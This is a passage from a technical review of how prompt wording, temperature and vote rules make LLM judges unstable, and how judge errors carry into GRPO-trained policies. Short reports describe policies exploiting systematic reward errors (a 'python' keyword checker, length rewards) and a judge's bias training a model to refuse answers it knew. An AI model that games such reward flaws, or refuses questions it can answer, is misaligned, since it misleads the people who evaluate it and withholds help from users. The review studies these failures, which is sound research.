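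A comparison of five judges used 24 rewordings, with two calls per combination. The table gives the results for 40 LLMBar items.

| Judge | Simple estimate | Corrected prompt part | Order part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.051 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.041 |

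After the correction, Qwen went from the highest value to the lowest, and Gemma 4 went from the lowest to the highest. The corrected values are much closer together, so most of the apparent difference between these judges came from random variation between calls. On these items, changing the order of the answers had three to eight times as much effect as rewording the prompt. In JudgeBench, however, wording affected GPT-OSS more than order did.

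Claude Haiku 4.5 also shows how the answer format can dominate a result. On JudgeBench, 82 per cent of its replies were invalid, mostly because they reached the length limit, so its scores mainly measure whether it produced a usable verdict.

### Why a lower temperature can increase the wording effect

A language model assigns each possible verdict a raw score, and the difference between two verdicts' scores determines their relative probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes the higher-scoring verdict more likely. At temperature 0, the model always chooses it, apart from small technical variations.

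Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a model of two wordings. One favours answer A by a score difference of a, and the other favours B by the same amount. The probability that a wording produces its favoured answer at temperature T is 1/(1 + exp(−a/T)), and the two parts of disagreement are

U_prompt = ½ tanh²(a/2T)

U_call = 1 / (2 cosh²(a/2T))

With a = 1, the values are:

| Temperature | Chance of the favoured answer | Prompt part | Call variation |
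|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The two parts always add up to 0.5. The two wordings make different answers more likely at every temperature, but at temperature 1 each wording often produces its less likely answer by chance. Lowering the temperature removes that randomness, so each wording gives a fixed answer that is the opposite of the other's.

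If both wordings favour the same answer, lowering the temperature far enough shrinks the effect of wording. Suppose a model answers A 60 per cent of the time under one wording and 90 per cent under the other. At temperature 0, it always answers A under both, so the wording effect disappears. The overall result therefore depends on how often different wordings favour different answers. Over 240 items, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the corrected prompt part on 177 items and lowered it on 55 for Qwen. For Gemma 4, it rose on 64 and fell on 12.

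The full results of the temperature experiment were:

| Part | Qwen, temperature 1 | Qwen, 0.2 | Qwen, 0 | Gemma 4, temperature 1 | Gemma 4, 0.2 | Gemma 4, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| Order | 0.055 | 0.147 | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Interaction | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Call variation | 0.354 | 0.083 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
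| Total | 0.430 | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.139 | 0.128 | 0.126 |

Total disagreement fell for both judges, so cooling did make verdicts more consistent overall. Nearly all the disagreement that remained was systematic.

Some common measures of sensitivity give the opposite impression because they ignore how often calls with the same wording agree. For Qwen, agreement between calls with different wordings rose from 57 to 71 per cent as the temperature fell, but agreement between calls with the same wording and order rose from 65 to 99 per cent, so the gap between the two grew from 8 to 28 points. ΔJSS, the measure in JudgeSense, avoids this mistake, but its losses come mostly from judges at temperature 0 and may be larger than the same judges would show at temperature 1.

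### Why temperature 0 does not establish robustness

Several judges described earlier, including those in Motif and CALM, ran at or near temperature 0. A low temperature makes a result easier to repeat with the same prompt, but a reworded prompt could still give a different result. The experiments on Qwen and Gemma 4 suggest that the effect of wording may be larger at these low temperatures than at temperature 1.

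Setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove variation between identical calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* tested four Gemini and Claude judges at this setting and found that the share of verdicts that varied ranged from 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku to 5–10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share was about 40 per cent in close cases.

Testing several temperatures with a single prompt also does not show the effect of wording. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the judge Mistral 3.2 gave 48 items nearly the same score at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.31 to 0.35. Changing the prompt's surface form partly restored the differences between the items' scores.

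### New calls, items and prompts

The original temperature experiment left some doubt about the increase in the wording effect, because the most cautious 95 per cent interval for Qwen (−0.057 to 0.126) included zero. Feng and colleagues therefore ran several more tests, fixing their plans and analyses before they collected the data.

| Test | Increase for Qwen | Increase for Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
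| Original experiment | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| New calls, same items and prompts | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| 120 new items from LLMBar and JudgeBench | 0.042 | 0.011 |
| 80 new items from RewardBench 2 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 120 more new items from all three benchmarks | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Original items, 24 new prompts | 0.039 | 0.011 |

Each figure is the corrected prompt part at temperature 0 minus its value at temperature 1. The intervals for all five new tests exclude zero for both judges. This is strong evidence that temperature affects the corrected prompt part in these two judges, although the effect in Gemma 4 is small. The other four judges each ran at a single temperature.

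The increase also appeared when only the order of the sentences changed. Twelve of the original 48 prompts contained the same five sentences in different orders. On these twelve, Qwen's prompt part rose from 0.007 to 0.046 as the temperature fell from 1 to 0. The result therefore does not depend on whether synonyms in the other prompts have exactly the same meaning.

Two language models checked whether each prompt in the full set of 48 asked the same question. They accepted all 48 and rejected four others whose meaning the researchers had deliberately changed. No human reviewed the prompts, and Feng and colleagues list human review as future work.

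### How the rule for ties changed the result by 9.84 points

Combining several calls can reduce both wording and order effects. Feng and colleagues tested a vote with four calls, using two wordings and showing the answers in both orders under each. An answer won only if it was the single most common verdict. Otherwise, the vote produced no decision.

When they cooled Qwen from temperature 1 to 0, the share of votes split two against two between the answers rose from 19.06 to 38.75 per cent. Scoring the same votes under two rules gave different conclusions about cooling:

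| Rule for a two-against-two split | Change in accuracy | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No decision, scored as not correct | −1.88 points | −14.43 to 10.68 |
| A fair coin chooses an answer | +7.97 points | −0.87 to 16.81 |
| Difference between the rules | 9.84 points | 1.68 to 18.01 |

The coin is right half the time, so the difference between the rules must equal half the increase in split votes (19.69/2). The difference between the two changes in accuracy is clearly different from zero, although neither change is on its own. This difference was smaller on new items, at 3.94 points on 200 items and 4.43 points on another 120. For Gemma 4, whose share of split votes hardly changed, it was 0.47 points in the original test.

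Position bias explains most of Qwen's split votes. A judge that always picks the answer shown first splits its four votes evenly when each answer comes first in two calls. At temperature 0, this happened in 905 of 929 split votes across five datasets.

A bias towards the answer shown first can lower accuracy even if the judge's average preference for the right answer stays the same. Suppose a judge votes four times, twice in each order, and picks the right answer 60 per cent of the time in both orders. The right answer then gets at least three votes 48 per cent of the time, and the votes tie 35 per cent of the time. Now suppose the judge always picks the right answer when it comes first, but only 20 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is still 60 per cent, but the right answer wins only 36 per cent of the time, and the votes tie the other 64 per cent. If a coin flip decides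 the ties, however, the bias raises accuracy from 65 to 68 per cent.

### When voting is better than a single call

Whether voting helps also depends on the rule for ties. The next table shows how accuracy on 120 new items changes when the four-call vote replaces a single call. These figures are calculated from the changes in wrong and missing decisions that Feng and colleagues report.

| Judge and temperature | Split vote gives no decision | Coin decides a split vote |
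|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1 | −3.4 points | +5.4 points |
| Qwen, 0 | −11.5 points | +1.7 points |
| Gemma 4, 1 | −5.4 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemma 4, 0 | −5.5 points | −0.6 points |

Voting without a coin lowered accuracy mainly because it left more items undecided. It also reduced wrong decisions by 13 to 15 points for Qwen and about 5 points for Gemma 4. Ignoring the extra calls, it was the better choice for Qwen if a missing decision did less than 57 per cent (at temperature 0) or 79 per cent (at temperature 1) as much harm as a wrong one. For Gemma 4, the limit was about 48 per cent.

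This trade-off applies directly to rewards learned from comparisons. In Motif and LCA, a tied vote gives neither option an advantage, while a wrong majority favours the wrong option. Breaking ties with a coin flip would turn each tie into a full preference with an even chance of being wrong. Voting and leaving ties unbroken is therefore a good choice if missing some useful rewards does much less harm than receiving wrong ones.

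When the judge's probabilities are available, averaging them can avoid many of these splits. Feng and colleagues tested TrustJudge, an existing method that averages each verdict's probability over both orders and picks the most likely verdict. With four calls per verdict, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 67.5 to 82.6 per cent and Gemma 4's from 78.8 to 82.3 per cent on 120 items at temperature 1.

Two wordings still led TrustJudge to different verdicts in 2.6 per cent of cases with Qwen and 4.3 per cent with Gemma 4. Nearly all of this disagreement was systematic, and doubling the number of calls hardly changed it. Averaging over several wordings, as CPMI does with its templates, could reduce it if the wordings cause different errors.

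### Changes that reduce one part and increase another

Adding worked examples to the prompt cut Qwen's prompt part from 0.0034 to 0.0001 on 152 JudgeBench items. But the order part rose from 0.098 to 0.167, and split votes from 28 to 37 per cent. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points when split votes gave no decision. The examples would have looked like a clear improvement in a test that measured only the effect of wording.

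Having Gemma 4 reason before its verdict increased the variation between calls from 0.023 to 0.077 on 80 items from RewardBench 2. In another experiment, on 32 items, the parts of the variation due to the prompt and to the interaction were lower with reasoning, but these decreases were not clear after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Wording can also change how much verdicts vary between calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the prompt that asked for step-by-step evaluation generally made verdicts less consistent across repeated calls, especially on questions that were already close. Measuring the variation under only one of the prompts would have missed this effect.

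### How many wordings and repeats a test needs

The correction needs at least two calls for each combination of item, wording and order. Without the correction, reducing the excess in the simple estimate below 0.005 would take about 35 calls per combination, given Qwen's call variation of 0.354 and 48 wordings.

More repeats also make small effects easier to detect. For N items, the smallest effect that a test can reliably distinguish from zero is roughly proportional to 1/(R√(NK)). Doubling the repeats halves it, while doubling the items or wordings reduces it by about 29 per cent. Feng and colleagues calculated guaranteed limits for two designs:

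| Items | Wordings | Calls per combination | Total calls | Effect detected at least 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 15,360 | 0.0226 or more |
| 152 | 6 | 16 | 29,184 | 0.0073 or more |

Both tests present the answers in two orders and allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The guarantees hold for any pattern of verdicts, so a test may detect smaller effects than those guaranteed.

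Repeating the same calls can't by itself show whether a result applies to other items or prompts. When Feng and colleagues treated their items and prompts as random samples, the items contributed more to the uncertainty in Qwen's increase (a standard error of 0.0084) than the prompts did (0.0027). Once a test has a few dozen varied prompts, adding items is probably more useful than adding prompts.

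Choosing between a vote and a single call takes fewer calls. In a later analysis of 200 items, Feng and colleagues made the choice from eight calls per item, using two wordings, both orders and two repeats. Accuracy was on average only 0.19 points lower than if they had always chosen the better option. The method requires knowing the correct answers to the test items.

The correction doesn't require correct answers and works for any fixed list of verdicts, so researchers could use it with a judge that names the decisive step in a failed run. That task has no answer order to vary, so each wording gets half as many calls for the same K and R, and the excess in the simple estimate doubles to (K − 1) U_call / (KR). With two wordings, two calls each and call variation of 0.35, the excess would be about 0.09.

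Process rewards on a continuous scale need a different method. Scores on a five-point scale could be treated as separate categories, but a change from 4 to 5 would then count as much as a change from 1 to 5. Feng and colleagues tested only comparisons of two answers, so it is still unknown how large the wording effect is for step numbers or process rewards, and whether lowering the temperature increases it there too.

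## What an unstable judge does to a policy trained on its rewards

The rewording and temperature tests counted changed verdicts but did not train a policy. In training, each verdict becomes a reward, and the damage from a changed verdict depends on how the training method uses that reward. GRPO compares answers within a group, so one changed verdict affects every answer in the group.

### How one verdict changes a whole group

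GRPO samples several answers to the same question and gives each answer an advantage,

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. In a group of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, the advantages are:

| Answers scored 1 | Advantage of each 1 | Advantage of each 0 |
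|---|---|---|
| Four | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Three | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| None | – | 0 |

Suppose three answers score 1, and rewording the judge's prompt changes another answer's score from 0 to 1. That answer's advantage goes from −0.77 to +1, so training now encourages it. Training also encourages the original three less and penalizes the four remaining zeros more.

If only one answer has a 1 and rewording turns it into a 0, all eight rewards are equal and s is zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026), so the group gives no signal. If each answer independently receives a 1 with probability p, the share of groups without a signal is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸ (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). A stricter wording that lowers p from 10 to 5 per cent would raise that share from 43 to 66 per cent.

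If a new prompt raises all eight scores by the same amount, the advantages stay the same because the mean rises by that amount too. But dividing by the standard deviation s can magnify a trivial difference. Seven scores of 0.80 and one of 0.81 give the same advantages as seven scores of 0 and one of 1. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, so small differences in reward stay small.

### Training with different judge protocols

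In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed how a judge gave its verdicts and trained policies on the resulting rewards. The policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, learned to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science, with eight answers per group. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B, checked each answer against that question's own list of weighted criteria. An answer's reward was the total weight of the criteria it met, divided by the total of the positive weights.

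In the default protocol, the judge received one criterion per call, wrote a critique and then answered true or false. The researchers changed one feature at a time:

- The judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10.
- It gave the verdict first and the critique afterwards.
- It gave a verdict without a critique.
- It received all the criteria in one call.

A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on two medical and two scientific test sets. The table shows the average of the four published scores as a percentage.

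| Protocol | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen judge | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-OSS judge | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen judge | Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 27.0 | 28.9 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 40.7 | 42.6 |
| Verdict, then critique | 29.7 | 28.6 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Verdict only | 28.6 | 28.5 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| All criteria in one call | 25.5 | 28.1 | 40.3 | 41.6 |

The best protocol depended on the judge but not on the policy. Putting the verdict first worked best with the small Qwen judge, and ratings worked best with GPT-OSS-20B. For the weaker policy, training with GPT-OSS-20B gave better results under the default protocol, but training with the Qwen judge gave better results when the verdict came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it in its verdict.

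### Whether the more accurate or more stable judge trained the better policy

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing verdicts on stored answers with the majority vote of three stronger models. They measured stability by making five identical calls for each verdict, and by adding a sentence to the prompt that made the standard of evidence stricter or looser.

The judge's accuracy did not reliably predict which policy would be better. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts for both policies and both subjects, but training on ratings led to higher scores in seven of eight test comparisons. With the Qwen judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings, but training on them led to higher scores in only three of eight comparisons.

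Stability was no better a predictor of policy quality. Verdicts without a critique agreed most often across repeated calls, but policies trained on them did about as well as those trained under the default. Ratings were more stable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, but this greater stability coincided with better policies only for GPT-OSS-20B.

For the other two changes, better judgments more often came with better policies. Putting the verdict before the critique gave higher accuracy than both the default and verdicts alone in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, it also gave the verdicts that a stricter or looser standard affected least. It produced the best policy, or tied for the best, in 12 of 16 comparisons, eight of them with the Qwen judge and four with GPT-OSS-20B.

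Putting all the criteria in one call had the opposite effect. Accuracy and agreement between repeated calls both fell in seven of eight settings. Policy scores fell in 10 of 16 comparisons, five for each judge and five for each policy. The fall in policy scores is weak evidence, because a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses 23 per cent of the time.

The measures also score the two answer formats differently, which may partly explain why ratings look more stable. A rating that moves by one point still counts as 90 per cent agreement, whereas a changed true-or-false verdict counts as no agreement.

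Zhang and colleagues think ratings help by separating more answers. They calculated a tie rate, the share of answer pairs in a group with equal rewards, and a uniformity rate, the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. A group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has a tie rate of 54 per cent (15 of 28 pairs) but isn't uniform. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings.

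Other results in the same experiments don't fit this explanation. With the Qwen judge, putting the verdict first produced more ties than the default in every setting but better policies in all eight comparisons. When GPT-OSS-20B stopped writing critiques for Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers, the uniformity rate rose from 6.2 to 38.8 per cent, so more than a third of the groups provided no learning signal. The policy's two medical scores still rose by 0.1 or 0.2 points each.

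Many of the differences between protocols are no larger than the spread between repeated runs, and the number of runs is not stated. Each trained policy also has two test scores, so the 16 comparisons are not independent. *QUBRIC* (2026), which also used lists of criteria, trained policies of comparable quality with three judges, though one judge favoured longer answers.

### Turning the same verdicts into different rewards

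A judge's verdicts can stay the same while the reward changes, because someone has to choose a formula that turns verdicts into a number. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, calculated eight rewards from the same verdicts on 6,000 answers, in 1,000 groups of six. Three of the formulas work as follows when a question has 18 equally weighted criteria, all of them desirable:

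| Criteria met | Pass or fail | Hybrid | Complexity-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20 | 20 | 23.6 |
| 17 | 0 | 14.2 | 22.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 7.5 | 10.3 |

The hybrid reward is 15 times the share of criteria met, plus 5 for a perfect answer. The complexity-aware reward is 20 times that share raised to the power 1.2, multiplied by a bonus that grows with the number of criteria.

Under the pass-or-fail rule, only 21 of the 6,000 answers had a reward above zero, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have given GRPO no signal. The hybrid and complexity-aware rewards were above zero for 62 per cent of the answers. A rewording that flips one criterion can lower an answer's reward from 20 to 0 under the pass-or-fail rule, but the same flip lowers it by 5.8 points under the hybrid rule.

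Ahmadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with some of these rewards. Its accuracy on 500 heart-related questions rose from 36.2 per cent to 49.8 per cent with the hybrid reward and 50.2 per cent with the complexity-aware one, but only to 39.6 per cent with an older formula that adds up the verdicts with fixed weights. Another reward, called "neural", gave every answer some credit and correlated at 0.95 with the share of criteria met, but training with it did not significantly improve the model. So although GRPO needs a reward that varies between answers, that variation is not enough to make training work.

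They did not train a model with the pass-or-fail reward, and they report one training run per reward. Their significance tests account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs, so the gaps between formulas may be partly chance.

Their explanation for the complexity bonus, that it produces larger updates on questions with many criteria, also conflicts with GRPO's formula. All six answers to a question have the same number of criteria, so the bonus multiplies all six rewards by the same factor, and dividing by s cancels that factor. This may be why the two best rewards performed almost equally.

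As part of the formula, the program also counted a criterion as not met if the judge's reply was still unreadable after the retries. This lowers the reward when the criterion describes something desirable, but prevents a penalty when it describes something harmful.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards in language model training. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format. If a judge accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones at random, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

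J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, J is 0.7. Right answers still get higher rewards on average, so the policy improves, but more slowly. When J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

For GRPO, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the average gap in advantage as J/s. If half the answers are right, a perfect judge gives a gap of 2, and the judge in the example gives 1.4. Random errors can still push the policy the wrong way in any single group, but they average out over many groups. Asking the judge several times about each answer has a similar effect.

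Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards mostly agree. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO on clean rewards averaged 48.4 per cent on six benchmarks over three seeds. Its score fell to 47.8 when 10 per cent of right answers went unrewarded, and to 46.8 when 10 per cent of wrong answers were rewarded. But tolerance varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were flipped.

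Systematic errors can do far more damage because the policy can learn to trigger them. In another experiment in the review, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy dropped from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent.

### A consistent bias can grow in training

A judge can also be biased against one kind of question. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs, using GRPO to train two models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

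The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, Llama refused to name 98 per cent of the former capitals it could name before. It could still produce most of them, giving the right capital for 94 per cent of those it had refused when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

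To show that those few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a less strict judge's rejections and set only the 12 verdicts by hand. Llama refused 5 per cent of the former capitals in the test when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90 per cent when all 12 were rejected. Random rejections at the same level of strictness removed only 4 to 5 per cent.

The trained model also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than its judge did. One judge rejected 84 per cent of right answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day states. The model trained on its rewards refused 89 per cent of questions about former states but only 5 per cent of those about present-day states.

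Yue and Vance's results suggest what a consistent wording bias could do, although they did not reword any judge's prompt. Twelve questions out of 750 is 1.6 per cent. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss of agreement below 2 per cent as too small to matter in practice, so a rewording that changed only those 12 verdicts would pass their test. The policy could still lose most of a category as a result. Measures of prompt sensitivity for training should therefore record which verdicts change as well as how many.

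How strictly answers are judged also affects the trained policy. Yue and Vance took each judge's probability that an answer was correct and accepted answers above a threshold. With one judge at its default threshold of 0.5, Llama refused none of the former capitals. When they raised the threshold until that judge accepted half of the untrained model's answers, Llama refused 88 per cent. An instruction to accept only direct evidence, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' stability test, might have a similar effect, but nobody appears to have trained a policy to test this.

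Adding more judges did not remove the bias, because the judges that Yue and Vance used shared a bias against answers about former states. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two trained models lost 85 and 95 per cent of the category. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) recommends combining judges that disagree, which can reduce errors that they don't share.

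Mistakes about single answers spread much less. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Scattered changes in verdicts are therefore less harmful than the same number concentrated on one kind of question. An answer's form is an exception, since in all eight runs that rewarded long answers, the models also gave longer answers to new questions.

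### Experiments that change only the judge's prompt

No published experiment appears to reword a judge's prompt without changing its meaning and then retrain the policy over several stated seeds. Motif's policy behaved differently in NetHack under two prompts, which is suggestive, but the prompts gave different instructions and the number of seeds is unknown. Zhang and colleagues tested their stricter and looser instructions only on stored answers.

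*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to the necessary design. In half of their experiments, Kim and Choi changed only the judge's system prompt, for example by telling it that it loved elephants. In the other half, they fine-tuned the judge to prefer an animal. They used GRPO to train a small model to write lists of invented syllables or numbers, and the reward was the log probability the judge assigned to each list. The model never received the judge's prompt, and the lists could not contain the animals' names.

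Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs that started from the same weights and used the same questions but had judges with different favourite animals. They ran 8 to 28 pairs for each of 46 combinations of model, judge, type of list and animals. In 17 combinations, the trained model's own preference moved measurably towards its judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent.

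They also changed the attitude in the judge's prompt for six combinations. The preference moved towards the animal in five of them when the prompt said the judge loved it, in three when it said the judge hated it, and in two when it mentioned the animal neutrally. A word in the judge's prompt can therefore affect the policy in a way that its meaning does not predict. These results don't show how far an ordinary paraphrase would move a policy, because changing the favourite animal changes the prompt's meaning, and the experiments used log probabilities rather than verdicts.

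In a related experiment, *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the system prompt of the model that answers the questions. It split the variance in average reward between system prompts into a part due to random variation between answers and a part due to the prompts, much as Feng and colleagues split a judge's disagreement. With two prompts that succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the random part falls from 0.12 with one answer per prompt to 0.0012 with a hundred, while the part due to the prompts stays at 0.01.

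Gao and colleagues found that differences between prompts outweighed random variation on a test of following precise instructions, but the reverse was true on competition mathematics. Averaging over more questions also shrank the differences between prompts, because different questions favoured different prompts. Their rewards came from fixed rules rather than a prompted judge, but the same cancellation could hide the effect of a judge's prompt wording if researchers report only a policy's average score.

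The missing experiment would need enough training runs to distinguish the effect of wording from random variation between runs. In Zhang and colleagues' default protocol with the Qwen judge, the weaker policy's scores had a standard deviation between runs of 0.6 points on one medical test and 2.1 points on one scientific test. Researchers would need about 6 runs per wording on the medical test and about 70 on the scientific test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference between two wordings. Pairing the runs, as Kim and Choi did, could reduce these numbers.

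## Whether another team could repeat the result

A training experiment is hard to check if its paper leaves out the prompts, the judge's version or the individual verdicts. One 2026 audit examines what credit assignment papers report, and another re-examines a study whose models went out of service within weeks.

### What 42 credit assignment papers report

Zhang's survey of credit assignment for language models includes a check of the full text of 42 papers that propose new methods.

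| Item | Papers that include it | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that gives credit to whole episodes | 40 | 2 do not |
| Test that isolates the credit assignment part (an ablation) | 39 | 3 do not |
| Same model, data and budget in the comparison | 19 | 21 partly, 2 not applicable |
| Extra cost of assigning credit, as a number | 21 | 2 an indirect number, 12 words only, 6 nothing, 1 not applicable |
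| Uncertainty from repeated training | 10 | 7 repeat only the evaluation, 2 use another statistical test, 2 are unclear, 21 give none |

Half of the papers give no measure of uncertainty. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning repeats the training, compared with 9 of the other 27. Repeating only the evaluation retests the same finished policy, so it misses any variation that the judge's verdicts caused during training.

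Zhang also lists replay details as an audited item but gives no count for them. A reader could use these details to tell whether a method restored the environment before trying another action or only fed the earlier text back into the model. Nineteen of the methods are meant to handle limited replay, but their papers may not all report how the replay worked.

The audit did not record whether papers print their prompts, so it can't show how many prompted judges another team could rebuild. Zhang's checklist for future papers includes the model's version, the training data and the average episode length, but not prompts.

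The 42 papers are not a random sample, and Zhang has not yet released the paper-by-paper results. The survey also contains at least one error. It describes LaRe as a method in which a language model explains each step in words, but in Qu and colleagues' paper the model writes a program before training. The counts are useful as a rough picture of the field.

### The CA-ID Card

Zhang proposes a form, the CA-ID Card, on which researchers state what their credit scores mean. The table fills in the card's six fields for a judge that names the decisive step in the key-and-door example. The entries in the last column are invented.

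| Field | What researchers declare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and estimand | What receives credit, and compared with what alternative | One step: picking up the key, compared with leaving it |
| Effective state | Everything that affects what happens next, and how much of it they observed or restored | The log gives the agent's position but not whether the door was locked |
| Intervention provenance | Whether the comparison comes from a real rerun, matched logs or a model's opinion | A judge's opinion of one log |
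| Downstream protocol | How the episode continues, when it ends, and how they score it and handle randomness | Same policy until step 10; reward of 1 if the door opens |
| Support and uncertainty | Whether the data contain both actions, how many repeats there are, and the margin of error | 20 episodes with each choice; five calls per log |
| Optimization interface | How the credit enters training | The named step receives 1, the others 0 |

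Most fields have a test. To test provenance, researchers compare the evidence that is easier to collect with real reruns of the same cases. In the example, they would restore the situation at step 1, make the agent leave the key, and check whether the judge's verdict agrees with the result. Until they do this, the verdict is a proxy, the weakest of Zhang's four levels of evidence.

No independent team has yet tested whether the card works in practice. It also has no field for the prompt or the parser, so two teams could fill in identical cards while giving their judges different prompts.

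### A noise floor from identical reruns

Real reruns vary too, so Zhang asks for a noise floor from repeated identical branches. The evidence for this comes from Matteson (2026), *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*. Matteson interrupted models partway through school mathematics problems, at points where they had nearly chosen a different token. The model then finished the solution several times with each of the two tokens, and the difference in success rate was the original token's credit.

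Matteson ran the same batch of continuations twice from the model's stored internal state, then a third time after feeding the text back in as a new prompt, using the same random seeds each time. In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the credit's sign (positive, zero or negative) differed between the two identical passes at 15.1 per cent of the 636 positions compared. After re-feeding, it differed at 33.8 per cent. Most changes were between zero and a non-zero value, and only 1.1 and 3.9 per cent, respectively, were reversals between positive and negative.

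These differences arose despite the seeds because the way a computer rounds numbers during a calculation depends on how the software groups calls into batches. When Matteson used software that keeps the arithmetic in a fixed order, all three passes gave identical results.

Average credit over many tokens hardly changed, but the selection of individual tokens was less reliable. Matteson selected every token whose credit had an absolute value of at least 0.5, then compared two selections by dividing the number of tokens in both by the number in either. This overlap was 0.84 for the identical passes and 0.68 after re-feeding. A method that trains only on "critical" tokens would therefore train on a noticeably different set.

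The noise floor also limits how well a judge can score against reruns. If identical reruns disagree on 15 per cent of signs, a judge that disagrees with one of them at a similar rate may be no less accurate than the reruns.

### Two worlds with the same log

Zhang's case of two worlds with identical logs rests on a hidden coin. The version below adds a button to make it concrete.

Before each episode, a coin lands heads or tails. The agent presses the button after heads and waits after tails. The log contains the action and the reward but not the coin, and the reward is always 1. The table shows the reward for each action in two possible worlds, including the actions the agent never took.

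| Coin | Action taken | World A, press | World A, wait | World B, press | World B, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Press | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tails | Wait | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Pressing has an average credit relative to waiting of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 in world A and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in world B. Yet both worlds produce the same logs, half "press, reward 1" and half "wait, reward 1". More logs would not distinguish the worlds, because the agent never waits after heads or presses after tails.

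A judge cannot distinguish world A from world B using these logs. A verdict that pressing helped would be right in world A and wrong in world B, no matter how stable it is across calls and wordings.

A language model might draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that buttons usually do something useful. That could lead it to the right answer, but the answer would then depend on an assumption that researchers can test only with a rerun, not from the logs. If they restore an episode in which the coin landed heads and make the agent wait, the reward is 0 in world A and 1 in world B.

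The coin example proves that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026; not the survey's author) tested real credit signals against reruns in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. An early abstract reported that scores from a language model judge, like the other signals tested, were no better than chance at identifying the steps that mattered. A later version calls the evidence "control-sensitive", so the result may depend on the choice of comparison. The abstract also distinguishes a correct step from one that changes the outcome. For example, a judge may correctly rate turning on a lamp as sensible but fail to detect that the task would have succeeded anyway.

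### An audit of a reproducibility ranking

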